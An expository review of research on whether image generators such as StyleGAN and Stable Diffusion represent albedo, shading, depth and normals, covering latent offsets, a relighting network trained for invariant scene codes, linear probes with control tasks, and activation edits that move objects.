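The most surprising result is that, in the examples shown, the product of StyleGAN's albedo and shading maps fits the picture clearly better than the product of the guiding network's maps. The team searched for the two offsets independently, and neither search included a term that rewarded maps whose product matched the picture. They conclude that StyleGAN appears to "know" that the two maps should multiply to give the image.

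Part of this could come from the guide, Forsyth and Rock's network. They had no true albedo or shading to train on, so they made artificial albedo from patches of flat colour and artificial shading from smooth random fields with a few sharp edges. They multiplied the two together and trained the network to recover each from the product. They also trained it on pieces of real photographs, with a loss that penalised any difference between the photograph and the product of the two maps. Although the two searches were independent of each other, their targets came from this same network, which had already learned to produce albedo and shading that multiply to give the original image.

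However, this does not explain why StyleGAN's residual is smaller than the guide's. Let A and S be the guide's maps and r = I − A × S its residual. If StyleGAN's maps differ from the guide's by a and s, StyleGAN's residual is

I − (A + a)(S + s) = r − A s − S a − a s

A perfect imitation has a = s = 0 and the same residual as the guide. StyleGAN can achieve a smaller residual only if its departures from the guide cancel some of r, and neither search optimized for that.

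StyleGAN's smaller residual may come from sharper fine detail. Forsyth and Rock average their network's results over many overlapping tiles at several scales, and they warn that this can blur details and enlarge the residual. Suppose a wall with albedo 0.8 and shading 0.5 has a thin dark line with albedo 0.2, so the line's brightness is 0.10. If averaging gives the line an albedo of 0.5, the product there is 0.25 and the residual has a magnitude of 0.15. StyleGAN draws its picture and its maps with the same layers, which may put the line in the same place in all of them. If its albedo map gives the line 0.3, the product is 0.15 and the residual shrinks to 0.05. The generator could achieve this just by keeping its lines sharp, without representing the fact that albedo and shading multiply. The size of StyleGAN's lead also depends on whether the guide's maps went through Forsyth and Rock's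 residual correction.

A better test would use albedo and shading targets that don't multiply to give the complete picture. *StyLitGAN* (Bhattad and Forsyth, 2022) had already introduced several versions of the guiding network, some of which put fine edges in the shading and one of which puts them in the albedo. An experimenter could take the albedo targets from a version that leaves fine edges out of albedo and the shading targets from the version that leaves them out of shading, so that the product of the targets would lack fine edges. If StyleGAN's maps still multiplied to give the complete picture, that property would clearly come from the generator.

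### Swapping the halves of a picture

If offsets could turn StyleGAN's pictures into anything, finding offsets for depth or albedo would reveal nothing special about either. To test whether they could, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of every picture. They found none and concluded that StyleGAN is not a general image-processing machine.

The control rules out the broadest version of the objection, but it is too easy to pass. An offset changes each channel's strength by the same rule at every position, while swapping the two halves of an image requires moving their contents. A depth map leaves every object in place. StyleGAN could therefore fail the swap because of how its layers use the code, whether or not it represents depth.

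A fairer control would keep everything in place and change only what the map represents. The experimenter could assign each kind of object an arbitrary grey level, for example 0.7 for beds, 0.2 for walls and 0.9 for pillows, and search for an offset that produces this map. This would serve the same purpose as a control task for a probe. If StyleGAN produced the arbitrary map as accurately as the depth map, the depth result would mostly show that offsets are good at repainting objects. Another useful target would be depth passed through an arbitrary function, so that brightness rises and falls several times between the camera and the back wall. This map contains the same geometry but is not a natural kind of picture.

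The paper's results suggest that StyleGAN might do well on the arbitrary grey levels. Bhattad and colleagues found separate offsets that mark all the beds, pillows, lamps, windows or paintings in a picture. They scored the maps by dividing the area where the predicted and reference regions overlap by the total area the two cover. StyleGAN averaged 82.0%, against 87.7% for DPT, a large network designed for such tasks. They count object maps as intrinsic images in an extended sense. But "bed" is a category, not a quantity in the equation for light, so offsets can evidently produce some aligned maps that are unrelated to the physics of the scene.

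### Normals under sixteen lightings

To test invariance, the team needed pictures of the same generated room under different lights. They got them by adding a relighting offset to the code. Adding the normals offset as well gives the normals for the relit room:

G(w+ + d_relight + d_normals)

They did this for 214 rooms under 16 lightings, and scored the normals under each lighting by their inner product with the room's average normals. The score is 1 if the normals never change. StyleGAN's scores stayed close to 1. The normals that the comparison networks predicted from the relit pictures changed by 8 degrees on average and by 14 in some cases. The team reports a similar trend for the other maps, but gives numbers only for normals.

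The relighting offsets came from StyLitGAN, which Bhattad, Soole and Forsyth (2024) published in a revised form. They also run a search on 2,000 generated pictures with frozen weights, but look for 16 offsets at once. Forsyth and Rock's network, or a variant of it, splits each picture into albedo, shading and sometimes gloss before and after an offset is applied. One loss penalises any change in the albedo. Another rewards variety in the shading. It reduces the shading and gloss from each offset to a short vector t_i, collects the inner products t_i · t_j in a matrix N, and equals

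−log det N

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². The loss is 0 if the vectors are at right angles, 1.66 if c = 0.9, and grows without limit as they become parallel. A classifier must also be able to tell which offset produced a relit picture, and another penalty prevents large black or white areas.

So the same network that guided the albedo and shading searches also helped to choose the lightings, which makes the invariance test circular for albedo. The relighting search kept offsets that leave the network's albedo estimate unchanged, and StyleGAN's albedo offset was chosen to match that estimate. If both searches worked, StyleGAN's albedo map should hardly change, regardless of what the generator represents. The supplement to *StyLitGAN* shows that without the albedo loss, the relighting offsets change the albedo considerably.

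A later stage of the selection is more independent, because it scores albedo change by comparing small patches of the pictures directly, without the decomposition network. The researchers ran 25 searches with different settings, kept 10 that together gave 160 offsets, removed the offsets that did too little, and chose the final 16 from the remaining 108. If a patch has albedo a, and its light is a smooth ramp p in one picture and q in the other, its two images are p × a and q × a. Multiplying each image by the other picture's ramp gives p × q × a both times. The researchers searched for the ramps that make the two products as similar as possible, and counted any remaining mismatch as a change in albedo. This assumes that the colour of the light stays the same, but one of the chosen offsets switches on an orange-tinged bedside lamp.

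The circularity is weaker for normals because the search did not hold any network's normals fixed, though an unchanged albedo map does keep most edges in place. Bhattad, Soole and Forsyth also ran an Omnidata normals network on photographs of 30 real rooms, each under 25 lightings. Its predictions again changed markedly with the light, so artificial relighting can't be the only cause of the instability. Fine-tuning the network on StyLitGAN's relit pictures made it about as stable as fine-tuning it on real photographs taken under many lights, and its average accuracy on a separate test set stayed the same. If the relit pictures had badly distorted the rooms, this training should have reduced that accuracy.

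Bhattad and Forsyth report very small local changes in geometry in their relighting videos, and larger ones with some versions of the decomposition. A network should respond to such changes, so a little of its 8 degrees may not be error.

A bigger problem is that StyleGAN and the comparison networks had different tasks. A comparison network gets only the relit picture and must infer the room's shape from it, despite a new shadow on the wall. StyleGAN gets the room's original code under all 16 lightings, plus an offset that is the same for every room, so it never has to recover the room from a picture. Its stable normals show that the code and the generator keep lighting and shape fairly separate, but they don't show that StyleGAN is better at inferring shape from pictures taken in difficult light.

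Let J(v) be the matrix of rates at which the output's pixels change with the code at v. To first order, the relighting offset changes the picture by J(w+) d_relight, which is large, and changes the normals map by J(w+ + d_normals) d_relight, which is close to 0. This could mean that the part of the code that controls light has no influence on normals, or that StyleGAN barely responds to any offset of that size once it is producing normals maps. An experimenter could tell these apart with offsets of equal size that move the furniture, which should change the normals. StyLitGAN also has offsets that recolour surfaces under constant light, which should change the albedo map but not the normals.

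The losses used to find the relighting offsets reward constant albedo and varied shading, and contain no information about lamps or windows. Yet one offset tends to switch on the bedside lamps across rooms, and another brings in light through the windows, with matching soft shadows and reflected light. When Bhattad, Soole and Forsyth scaled an offset up or down, the light changed smoothly. Because an offset changes the latent code rather than a particular activation, these results do not show where in the network light is represented. They do show that StyleGAN can change the lighting while keeping the room largely the same, which memorised pictures would not explain.

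### Unchanged weights and real photographs

Bhattad and colleagues anticipate the objection that the reference networks supplied the knowledge. They answer that other people trained the generator, that it had never seen an intrinsic image, and that the search changes none of its weights. The search adds only one offset per kind of map, found with at most 2,000 examples. This is a good answer to the strong form of the objection, because a few thousand numbers shared by all scenes cannot encode a depth estimator. Sharing one offset across scenes also suggests why StyleGAN's normals could be steadier than those of the network that guided the search. A single offset cannot easily reproduce errors that vary from picture to picture, so many of those errors may average out.

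The experiment provides weaker evidence about what the generator does with the maps. The team suggests that StyleGAN can produce intrinsic images because their spatial patterns are closely linked to those of ordinary pictures and because they are useful in rendering. The experiment bears mainly on the first reason, and closely linked patterns would also help an offset produce an aligned map with no physical meaning. The second reason concerns how StyleGAN makes ordinary pictures. The depth map comes from a separate run with a different code, so it cannot show whether the network used depth when it drew the bedroom. Testing that would require changing the depth information during the ordinary run and checking whether objects change size or begin to cover each other differently.

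The team also admits that the method does not work reliably on real photographs. An experimenter first has to search for a code that reproduces the photograph, a step called inversion. Current inversion methods can find a code that produces the right picture but lies in a part of the code space where the offsets no longer have their usual meaning, so adding the depth offset may not give the right depth map. This rules out the most direct test, which would compare StyleGAN's maps with measured depth or albedo. Relighting may work better after inversion, since the supplement to *StyLitGAN* shows one real bedroom relit this way, with offsets that the researchers picked by hand to match real photographs of the room. In *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024), the same group later trained a relighting network on StyLitGAN's pictures but judged it only by eye, because scores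 on generated images would be "of dubious value".

The offsets also failed on a larger generator. With StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, 10,000 generated pictures gave only rough normals that lacked much of the reference's detail. Bhattad and colleagues could not tell whether the method needed changing or the model's code space was hard to manipulate, so the failure doesn't show that StyleGAN-XL lacks the information. By 2024, Bhattad's slides *What do Generative Image Models Know?* showed intrinsic images from a StyleGAN-XL trained on faces and from diffusion and autoregressive models. Those maps came from small trained adapters, which alter the model's computation more than a fixed offset does and so weaken the argument that relies on leaving the weights unchanged.

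## A relighting network trained to keep its scene code constant

Bhattad and colleagues needed another network's albedo maps to find StyleGAN's albedo offset. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used no such maps in *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight*. They trained their network on photographs of the same room under different lights, and it can produce an albedo-like image although its training data included none. However, the training loss penalises any change in part of the network's internal code when the light changes, so the stability of that part is not a discovery.

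### Two codes from each photograph

The network takes a photograph of the scene to be relit and a reference photograph with the desired lighting. An encoder turns each photograph into a scene code and a lighting code. The scene code is a set of feature maps, the finest of which has 128 × 128 cells. The lighting code is a list of 16 numbers, averaged over the whole picture. A decoder generates a new picture from the scene photograph's scene code and the reference photograph's lighting code.

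During training, both photographs show the same scene. Call them I₁ and I₂, their scene codes C₁ and C₂, and their lighting codes L₁ and L₂. The loss trains the decoder D to satisfy

D(C₁, L₂) ≈ I₂ and D(C₂, L₂) ≈ I₂

The network gets no description of the light, not even a number for the lamp that was on.

This set-up offers a shortcut. L₂ comes from the very photograph that the decoder has to reproduce, so the encoder could pack the answer into the lighting code. With only 16 numbers that is difficult, and a further restriction, called constrained scaling, makes it harder. The lighting code acts on the decoder's input features F only through

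F′ = F × (1 + α tanh(m(L)))

where m is a small network that gives one number per channel. The tanh function keeps that number between −1 and 1, and α is 0.005, so a feature with the value 2 can move only between 1.99 and 2.01. The factor is also the same at every position. To draw a shadow, the decoder has to work out from the scene code where the shadow falls.

In exact arithmetic, a narrow range can hold as much information as a wide one, because the decoder can magnify the differences. The restriction works by making this magnification hard to learn, so only an experiment can show how much it helps. When Zhang and colleagues removed the restriction, the relighting error on new scenes rose from 0.297 to 0.471, which is worse than the 0.384 from returning the input photograph unchanged.

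### How the regulariser prevents collapse

For each feature map in the scene code, the invariance loss is

‖C₁ − C₂‖ + 0.001 × (regulariser)

If the code were identical for every photograph, the first term would be 0, but the decoder could not draw the room. Partial collapse is the more realistic danger. Suppose the feature vectors at different positions differ by about 0.5, and a change of light moves each of them by 0.1. If the encoder squeezes all its vectors towards one direction, so that every difference shrinks to a tenth of its size, the light moves them by only 0.01 and the penalty falls tenfold. But the effect of the light is still a fifth as large as the differences within the scene. Predicting darker paint lowers the change in albedo in the same way.

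The regulariser blocks it by measuring how widely the vectors spread. Write C as a matrix with one row for each of n positions and one column for each of d channels, and scale every row to length 1. The coding rate is

R(C) = log det(I + (d / nλ²) CᵀC)

where I is the identity matrix and λ a constant. Take two positions, two channels and λ = 0.1. If both vectors point the same way, the determinant is 201 and R is 5.3. If they are at right angles, it is 101² = 10,201 and R is 9.2. The regulariser penalises the gap between R(C) and the coding rate of vectors with random directions, so squeezing the code is no longer free.

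A code can be widely spread and perfectly invariant without describing the room, for example if it records only each cell's position in the frame. The relighting loss rules out such a code.

### Relighting unfamiliar rooms

The photographs come from the MIT multi-illumination dataset, which shows 1,015 indoor scenes under the same 25 flash set-ups, for a total of 25,375 images. The team trained the network on 985 scenes and kept 30 for testing. For each test photograph, they drew 12 references from other scenes and compared each output with a real photograph of the test room under the reference's lighting. Training never used a reference from another room, so the test requires the network to transfer lighting between rooms, which the loss did not.

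The main comparison was with SA-AE, an earlier relighting network trained on photographs labelled with their lighting. The table shows root-mean-square errors before and after a correction that rescales each colour channel of the output by its best-fitting factor.

| Method | Error | Error after colour correction |
|---|---|---|
| Input photograph, unchanged | 0.384 | 0.312 |
| SA-AE with light labels | 0.288 | 0.232 |
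| SA-AE without light labels | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| Latent intrinsics | 0.297 | 0.222 |
| Latent intrinsics, no regulariser | 0.315 | 0.232 |
| Latent intrinsics, no limit on scaling | 0.471 | 0.352 |

The new network's error is close to the supervised network's, and is lower once the correction removes overall colour shifts. SA-AE without labels has a higher error than the unchanged photograph. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its lighting code, which is small but lacks constrained scaling and carries parts of the reference room into the output. Removing the regulariser raises the error by only 5% or 6%, perhaps because the decoder can partly compensate for a squeezed code. The best corrected error is only 29% below that of the unchanged photograph, so much of the target light is still missing or misplaced.

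### Setting the scaling factor to zero

If α is 0, then F′ = F and the lighting code has no effect. The decoder produces an image from the scene code alone, and this image looks like an albedo map.

This probably happens because the scaling is symmetric. Tanh ranges equally far above and below 0, and a second regulariser spreads the lighting codes out, so a factor of exactly 1 is in the middle of the factors the decoder received in training. The picture should then show the room under a light somewhere in the middle of the 25 lights. If that light is even, the shading is nearly constant and the picture is proportional to the albedo.

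The folded card with albedos (0.8, 0.2) shows how this could happen. Its images were (0.40, 0.10) under light 1 and (0.20, 0.20) under light 2, which shone straight at the second face. A third light shining straight at the first face, with shading (1.0, 0.25), would give the image (0.80, 0.05). The average of the three images is (0.467, 0.117), and the ratio between the patches is 4, the same as for the paint. A network could therefore produce an albedo-like picture by learning to output the average photograph of a room. Corners that every flash leaves dim would look dark in that average, but a true albedo picture would not darken them. Comparing the α = 0 pictures with the average of each test room's 25 photographs would show whether the network does more than averaging.

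Zhang and colleagues scored these pictures against the human judgements in Intrinsic Images in the Wild, which were not used to train the network. At the usual 10% threshold, the network's WHDR was 28.97%, the worst in their comparison. Intrinsic Diffusion, a model trained on computer graphics with known albedo, scored 22.61%. Choosing the best threshold on a separate set of human judgements cut the network's score to 19.09%. Also flattening the pictures, which evens out small colour variations, cut it to 15.81%. With both steps, Intrinsic Diffusion scored 17.10%.

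Flattening alone, at the usual threshold, gave 17.64%, removing about 39% of the original disagreement. Leftover shading on walls would produce the kind of small variations that flattening evens out. The team shows an example in which flattening the photograph leaves strong lighting in place, but a WHDR for flattened photographs would show how much the network contributes to the 15.81% score. These scores come from a version trained with α = 0.01. The version that relights best, with α = 0.005, scored 31.81% without the extra steps and 16.02% with them.

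### What emerged and what the loss imposed

Zhang and colleagues trained the network to keep its scene code constant across lightings, although they use the word "emerge" for intrinsics in their title. The albedo-like picture is stable as a result, because at α = 0 the decoder receives only the scene code. They show that these pictures hardly change across the lightings of a test room, while Intrinsic Diffusion's maps shift in colour. This is evidence that the invariance carries over to new rooms, though under the same 25 flashes.

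The main finding is that the α = 0 picture resembles albedo, even though no term in the loss rewards this. The picture could have looked like the room under one particular flash without increasing the loss. Producing it also required no fitted offset or probe, although the better scores used a threshold set from human judgements.

How surprising this is depends on how much the pairs give away. Two aligned photographs of one scene contain a great deal of information about what light changes and what it leaves alone. Li and Snavely (2018), in *Learning Intrinsic Image Decomposition from Watching the World*, had already used such information from time-lapse videos. Their network outputs albedo and shading maps, and one loss penalises differences between the albedo maps of a sequence. Another loss combines the shading from each frame i with the albedo from every frame j, and penalises

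(log Iᵢ − log Aⱼ − log Sᵢ)²

Invariance and recombination leave the paint open, so Li and Snavely added losses that favour smooth shading and similar albedo at similar-looking points.

Zhang and colleagues' network has no albedo output, no multiplication of albedo by shading and no smoothness loss, so its result is stronger than a decomposition network's success at the task it was explicitly trained to do. However, its narrow lighting code seems to impose some of the same constraints. A blank albedo map meets both criteria only if the shading contains the whole picture, and the code's 16 numbers cannot hold a picture.

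Zhang and colleagues go further and say that the model clearly "knows" albedo and something about lamps. Judging by eye, they found that their network turned on bedside lamps in bedrooms generated by StyleGAN, although its training set contained no bedrooms. The decoder gets information about the room only through the scene code, so it certainly uses that code, but this doesn't show that the code keeps paint separate from shape. An experimenter could test for this separation by replacing the feature vectors of a white wall with those of a red one and checking whether the wall turns red under every lighting code while the shadows stay in place.

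### Later systems that train on the same criteria

*LumiNet* (2024) combined latent intrinsics with a diffusion model. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Semantic Encoders Can Harm Relighting Performance*, then built on LumiNet because, they argue, the original codes work only for the kinds of light and material in their training photographs. They add features from a frozen vision encoder to the scene code, keep the regulariser, and penalise each code's distance from the mean over M lightings:

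Σ ‖Cₘ − (C₁ + … + C_M) / M‖

For two lightings this sum equals ‖C₁ − C₂‖, so the change matters only when a batch contains more.

The choice of encoder made a large difference to the relighting error in Xing and colleagues' system. The error was 0.138 without added features. It fell to 0.126 with RADIO (an encoder trained to imitate several others) and 0.129 with MAE, but rose to between 0.163 and 0.169 with CLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3. The researchers suggest that training for recognition removes details of colour and texture that relighting needs. If so, features can be insensitive to light and still make a poor scene code. MAE also lowered structural similarity from 0.553 to 0.485, so its advantage is less clear than the error alone would indicate.

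On the original test across rooms, the full system barely improved on Zhang and colleagues' network before colour correction (0.294 against 0.297) and did worse after it (0.231 against 0.222). On everyday photographs, 23 participants clearly preferred its lighting, which scored 0.93 for matching the target light, against 0.13 for the older network. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their system still confuses surface colour with the colour of the light.

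Other systems get the separation from a supervised model. *PIXLRelight* (Farinha and Clark, 2026) trains on the same 985 scenes and two further datasets, but a frozen decomposition network supplies albedo, shading and a residual term for the target photograph. Together these maps contain nearly the whole target picture, far more than a 16-number code can hold. Good relighting by this system is therefore not evidence that albedo emerges from training on pairs.

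Real pairs are scarce, so some teams generate them. *SpectralSplat* (2026), a method for reconstructing driving scenes, uses artificially relit images and penalises any difference between the base colours it predicts from the original and relit versions. *Relit-LiVE* (2026) relights video, and its final training stage compares pairs of relit results for consistency. In both cases, the model can also learn to ignore errors in the artificial lighting.

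### Why a training criterion is weak evidence

Passing a test is evidence that a model separates paint from light only if a model that doesn't separate them would probably fail. If the model was trained on the test's own criterion, such a failure is no longer likely, because training favours any solution that passes, whether or not it separates paint from light. Success on new scenes still shows that the solution generalises, but not that it separates the two.

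Training experiments show that a network's score on a criterion can fall much more than its accuracy. *MVID* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decomposition network on several views of a scene, with one loss for recombination and another for agreement between the albedo maps of different views. Without the agreement loss, agreement on real scenes fell from 25.14 to 22.95 decibels, or about 66% more squared error. Albedo accuracy on synthetic scenes fell only from 24.72 to 24.38 decibels, or about 8% more squared error. The two figures come from different scenes, so the comparison is rough. Removing the recombination loss reduced accuracy more, to 22.80 decibels, so a criterion can be a useful training signal even when it has become a poor test.

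Corbi and colleagues report that adding a small recombination loss cut the recombination error on ARAP, a set of rendered images, from 0.0207 to 0.0186, but the albedo's mean squared error rose from 0.0371 to 0.0670. Anyone who looked only at the recombination error would have concluded that the decomposition had improved.

### A test outside the loss

A held-out test of Zhang and colleagues' network would need new rooms, new kinds of light and a reference that the loss never used. Wu and colleagues' grey-card measurements would suit this test because the team photographed some of its 46 scenes under more than one lighting. Du and colleagues already test MVID on this dataset without training on it. A tester could produce the α = 0 picture for each photograph, without flattening or a tuned threshold, and compare it with the measured albedo. Using one scale factor for all the photographs of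 a scene would allow for the unknown overall brightness without hiding changes between them. The tester should also compare the unprocessed photographs with the measured albedo in the same way, as a baseline.

Testing under new lights is as important as testing in new rooms. Farinha and Clark photographed six further rooms, each under two everyday lightings, to test their system on light sources other than the dataset's flashes. They scored the relit pictures, but similar photographs that included a grey card would also allow a test of albedo.

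Repainting a wall without changing the lamps would test the other half of the separation between scene and lighting. The scene code should change at the wall, and the lighting code should stay nearly the same, apart from the effect of light bouncing off the new paint. Zhang and colleagues' loss only compares photographs of the same room under different lights, so the network could not pass this test just because it had been trained on it.

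## Linear probes for depth in Stable Diffusion

The StyleGAN experiments did not establish whether a generator uses depth when it makes an ordinary picture. Chen and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion. They trained linear probes to predict depth from the network's activations while it was generating a picture, then edited those activations and checked whether the finished picture changed to match. Their results are good evidence that the network uses the main object's position, but weaker evidence that it uses depth, because the main edits only moved the depth map around the frame.

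### The probes and their labels

Chen and colleagues chose a version of Stable Diffusion trained without depth maps. They generated 1,000 pictures from 1,000 prompts, using 15 denoising steps for each. Two other networks supplied pseudo-ground truth. MiDaS, a depth estimator, gave every pixel a relative inverse depth, a unitless number that is larger for nearer surfaces. TRACER, which outlines the objects that stand out most to a human viewer, labelled every pixel as salient object or background. The team treated these labels as a crude, two-level version of depth.

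They then removed offensive and visibly corrupted pictures, pictures without depth (such as black-and-white comic art) and pictures in which TRACER found no object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to train the probes and 371 to test them. The scores therefore apply to pictures that suit the two labelling networks. If MiDaS makes a consistent error, a probe that reproduces it is scored as correct.

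The probes take their input from self-attention layers, in which each cell of the grid receives information from every other cell. Probes on convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells, generally did worse, which makes sense because judging depth usually requires comparing distant parts of a picture. The network has 16 self-attention layers. The encoder, its first half, shrinks the grid from 64 × 64 cells to 8 × 8, and the decoder, its second half, enlarges it again.

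The depth probe computes a weighted sum of the channels in each cell, using the same weights for every cell. For a layer with 16 × 16 cells, it has 1,280 weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the Huber loss between the probe's output, enlarged to 512 × 512 pixels, and MiDaS's depth map. The object probe has two sets of weights, one for objects and one for background, and assigns each pixel to the class with the higher output. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and step, for a total of 240 probes per property.

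### Scores by layer and denoising step

The team scored depth by root-mean-square error (RMSE) and object masks by the Dice coefficient. For two masks A and B,

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

| Source of activations | Objects, Dice, step 5 | Objects, Dice, step 15 | Depth, RMSE, step 5 | Depth, RMSE, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
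| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Its autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The scores improved steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. At the last step, the three 16 × 16 layers on the decoder side had depth errors between 0.474 and 0.522. The two on the encoder side had errors of 0.519 and 0.559, and the 8 × 8 layer in the middle had an error of 0.594.

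The last row of the table is an untrained-network baseline, a common control for probes. The experimenter keeps the network's architecture, replaces its trained weights with random ones, and trains the same kind of probe on the resulting activations. Any remaining success must come from the input, the architecture or the probe, because the network has learned nothing.

Stable Diffusion easily beats this baseline, but the baseline is low. If the object fills 30% of the frame, a mask covering the whole frame has a Dice coefficient of 2 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.46, which is better than 0.30. A more demanding comparison would use the average object mask and the average depth map of the training pictures. The object probe's 0.85 would probably still look good. The depth probe's 0.47 is harder to judge, because the ground is usually near at the bottom of a picture and far away higher up, and an average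 depth map would capture this pattern. The probe has no weights for position, but it can use any information about position in the activations.

A probe can score fairly well on depth from position in the image alone. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer trained only to classify images. This kind of network divides an image into patches. On photographs with measured depth, a linear probe at the eighth of the network's 12 layers had a mean error of 0.0875, or about 88 centimetres. With random weights, the error at the same layer was 0.1122, or about 112 centimetres. Sanghavi suggests that the untrained network does this well because it adds a position signal to each patch, and patches near the bottom of an indoor photograph tend to be closer. Training therefore reduced the error by only about 25 centimetres, so the 88-centimetre figure alone would overstate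 what training contributed.

### How early depth appears

Chen and colleagues were most surprised by how early the probes worked. The object probe outlined the main object at the second step, and the depth probe showed the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, when the decoded picture was still mostly noise. TRACER could not find the objects in these noisy pictures, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11.

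The comparison favours the probes, because MiDaS and TRACER had to work on noisy pictures. At every step, the network's output also implies an estimate of the clean picture. If x_t is the noisy latent code, ε̂ the noise that the network predicts and ᾱ_t the share of the original signal's variance that remains, the estimate is

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

An experimenter could decode x̂₀ and run MiDaS on the resulting image instead. Early estimates are blurry but may already show the layout of a room.

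Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, found that this choice can reverse the result. The experiments used diffusion models that generate human movement, where the joint positions determine exactly how well balanced the body is. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on one layer explained 85% of the variance in the finished motion's balance, while balance calculated from the clean estimate explained only 78%. But a flexible predictor trained on the estimate explained 89%, and adding the layer's activations did not improve it, so the probe's advantage was not evidence that the layer held extra information about balance. The one clear exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls. Adding the layer raised the variance explained from 35% to 43%, though this advantage faded as denoising went on.

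Chen and colleagues' literal claim still stands, since a probe can read depth from the activations while the picture is too noisy to make out. Their comparison doesn't establish whether the activations contain depth information that is not yet in the network's own estimate. Some of the early information may also come from the prompt, because "hotel room" already suggests a typical layout. An experimenter could check this by generating several pictures from each prompt and testing whether the probe predicts the differences between them, as Ghorbani did for motion.

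The autoencoder's poor depth score shows only that a linear probe can't extract depth from the probed layer. The error is still 0.84 at the last step, yet the finished picture must contain the depth information, because MiDaS computed the labels from it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained network shows what a probe can do without trained features. It does not show how much the probe itself learned from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a second task that has arbitrary answers. They worked with ELMo, a language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their answers.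 Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise so well that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

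Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe had almost the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words, and pictures have no equivalent of a vocabulary. A reasonable substitute for depth would be to train a new probe on the maps suggested earlier for StyleGAN, which give each kind of object an arbitrary grey level. If the depth probe had an error of 0.47 and the control probe an error of 0.50 on maps with the same spread of values, most of the depth score could come from recognising objects and assigning each a typical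 depth. If the control probe's error were 0.90, that explanation would fail.

Chen and colleagues did not run such a test. They argue that their pictures contain too many kinds of object for the probes to have learned features of particular ones. The probes also have limited capacity to memorise, since a 16 × 16 layer gives 246 × 256 = 62,976 training cells for 1,280 weights (though neighbouring cells are far from independent). But a linear probe might predict depth fairly well without memorising every object, by using a few broad rules, such as that sky is far away and people are near.

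### How powerful a probe should be

A linear probe can miss depth that a network encodes nonlinearly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using the most powerful probe available. It treats probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A weak probe underestimates this quantity, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that finds a property in the activations is no different from one that learns the task.

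Mutual information does not measure how a network organises what it computes. A depth estimator such as MiDaS can recover depth from raw pixels, so a powerful enough probe would find depth in the pixels at least as easily as in any layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more extreme case, in which a complex enough mapping can make a network with random weights appear to implement almost any computation.

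Those who favour powerful probes and those who favour linear ones are interested in different results. When a powerful probe fails despite plenty of data, that is better evidence that the information is absent than a linear probe's failure would be. A linear probe is more informative when it succeeds, because the network must already have done most of the processing needed to extract the information. Chen and colleagues therefore chose well in using a linear probe to test whether Stable Diffusion organises its activations by depth.

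More powerful probes also need more data. In Sanghavi's experiment, the lowest error was 0.0920 for a probe with about 197,000 weights and 0.0875 for the linear probe, which had 769. Sanghavi takes this as a sign that the network encodes depth linearly, but it could equally mean that 675 training photographs were too few for the larger probe.

One compromise that Belinkov describes is to report accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex. Another is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which counts both the probe's errors and the effort of learning it. (Adapters make the dispute harder to resolve, because they change the model's own computation as well as reading from it.)

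*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an example from language models in which a stronger probe helped, but only together with a control task. In ten cases, adding a vector to the activations made a model give the right kind of answer, although the model's own output layer could not decode that answer from any intermediate layer. A probe with a hidden layer could decode it in five of these cases, and no decoder worked in the other five. The control task exposed six false successes on a question about object colours, where the probe had learned which answers were common.

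### Moving objects by editing activations

Belinkov's main criticism applies to probes of any size. Researchers train the network first and the probe afterwards, and the probe's score does not depend on what the network goes on to do with its activations. A high score shows that a probe can decode the information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Chen and colleagues changed the activations:

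1. They generated a picture and took TRACER's mask of its main object.
2. They shifted the mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They did this five times for each of the 371 test pictures, with a different random shift each time.
3. They restarted the generator with the same prompt and the same initial noise, and paused it at a decoder-side self-attention layer.
4. Keeping the probe's weights fixed, they adjusted the layer's activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, then let the network continue.
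5. They repeated this at the decoder-side self-attention layers during the first five steps and left the other ten steps alone.
6. They ran TRACER on the new picture and compared its mask with the shifted one.

The median Dice coefficient with the shifted mask was 0.69 for the new picture's mask and 0.46 for the original picture's mask. The 0.46 is well above 0 because large objects still overlap their original positions after the shift. For example, a square 300 pixels wide that moves 105 pixels in each direction still overlaps (195 / 300)² = 42% of its original area. Editing during later steps could not effectively move the object, which suggests that the network settles the layout early.

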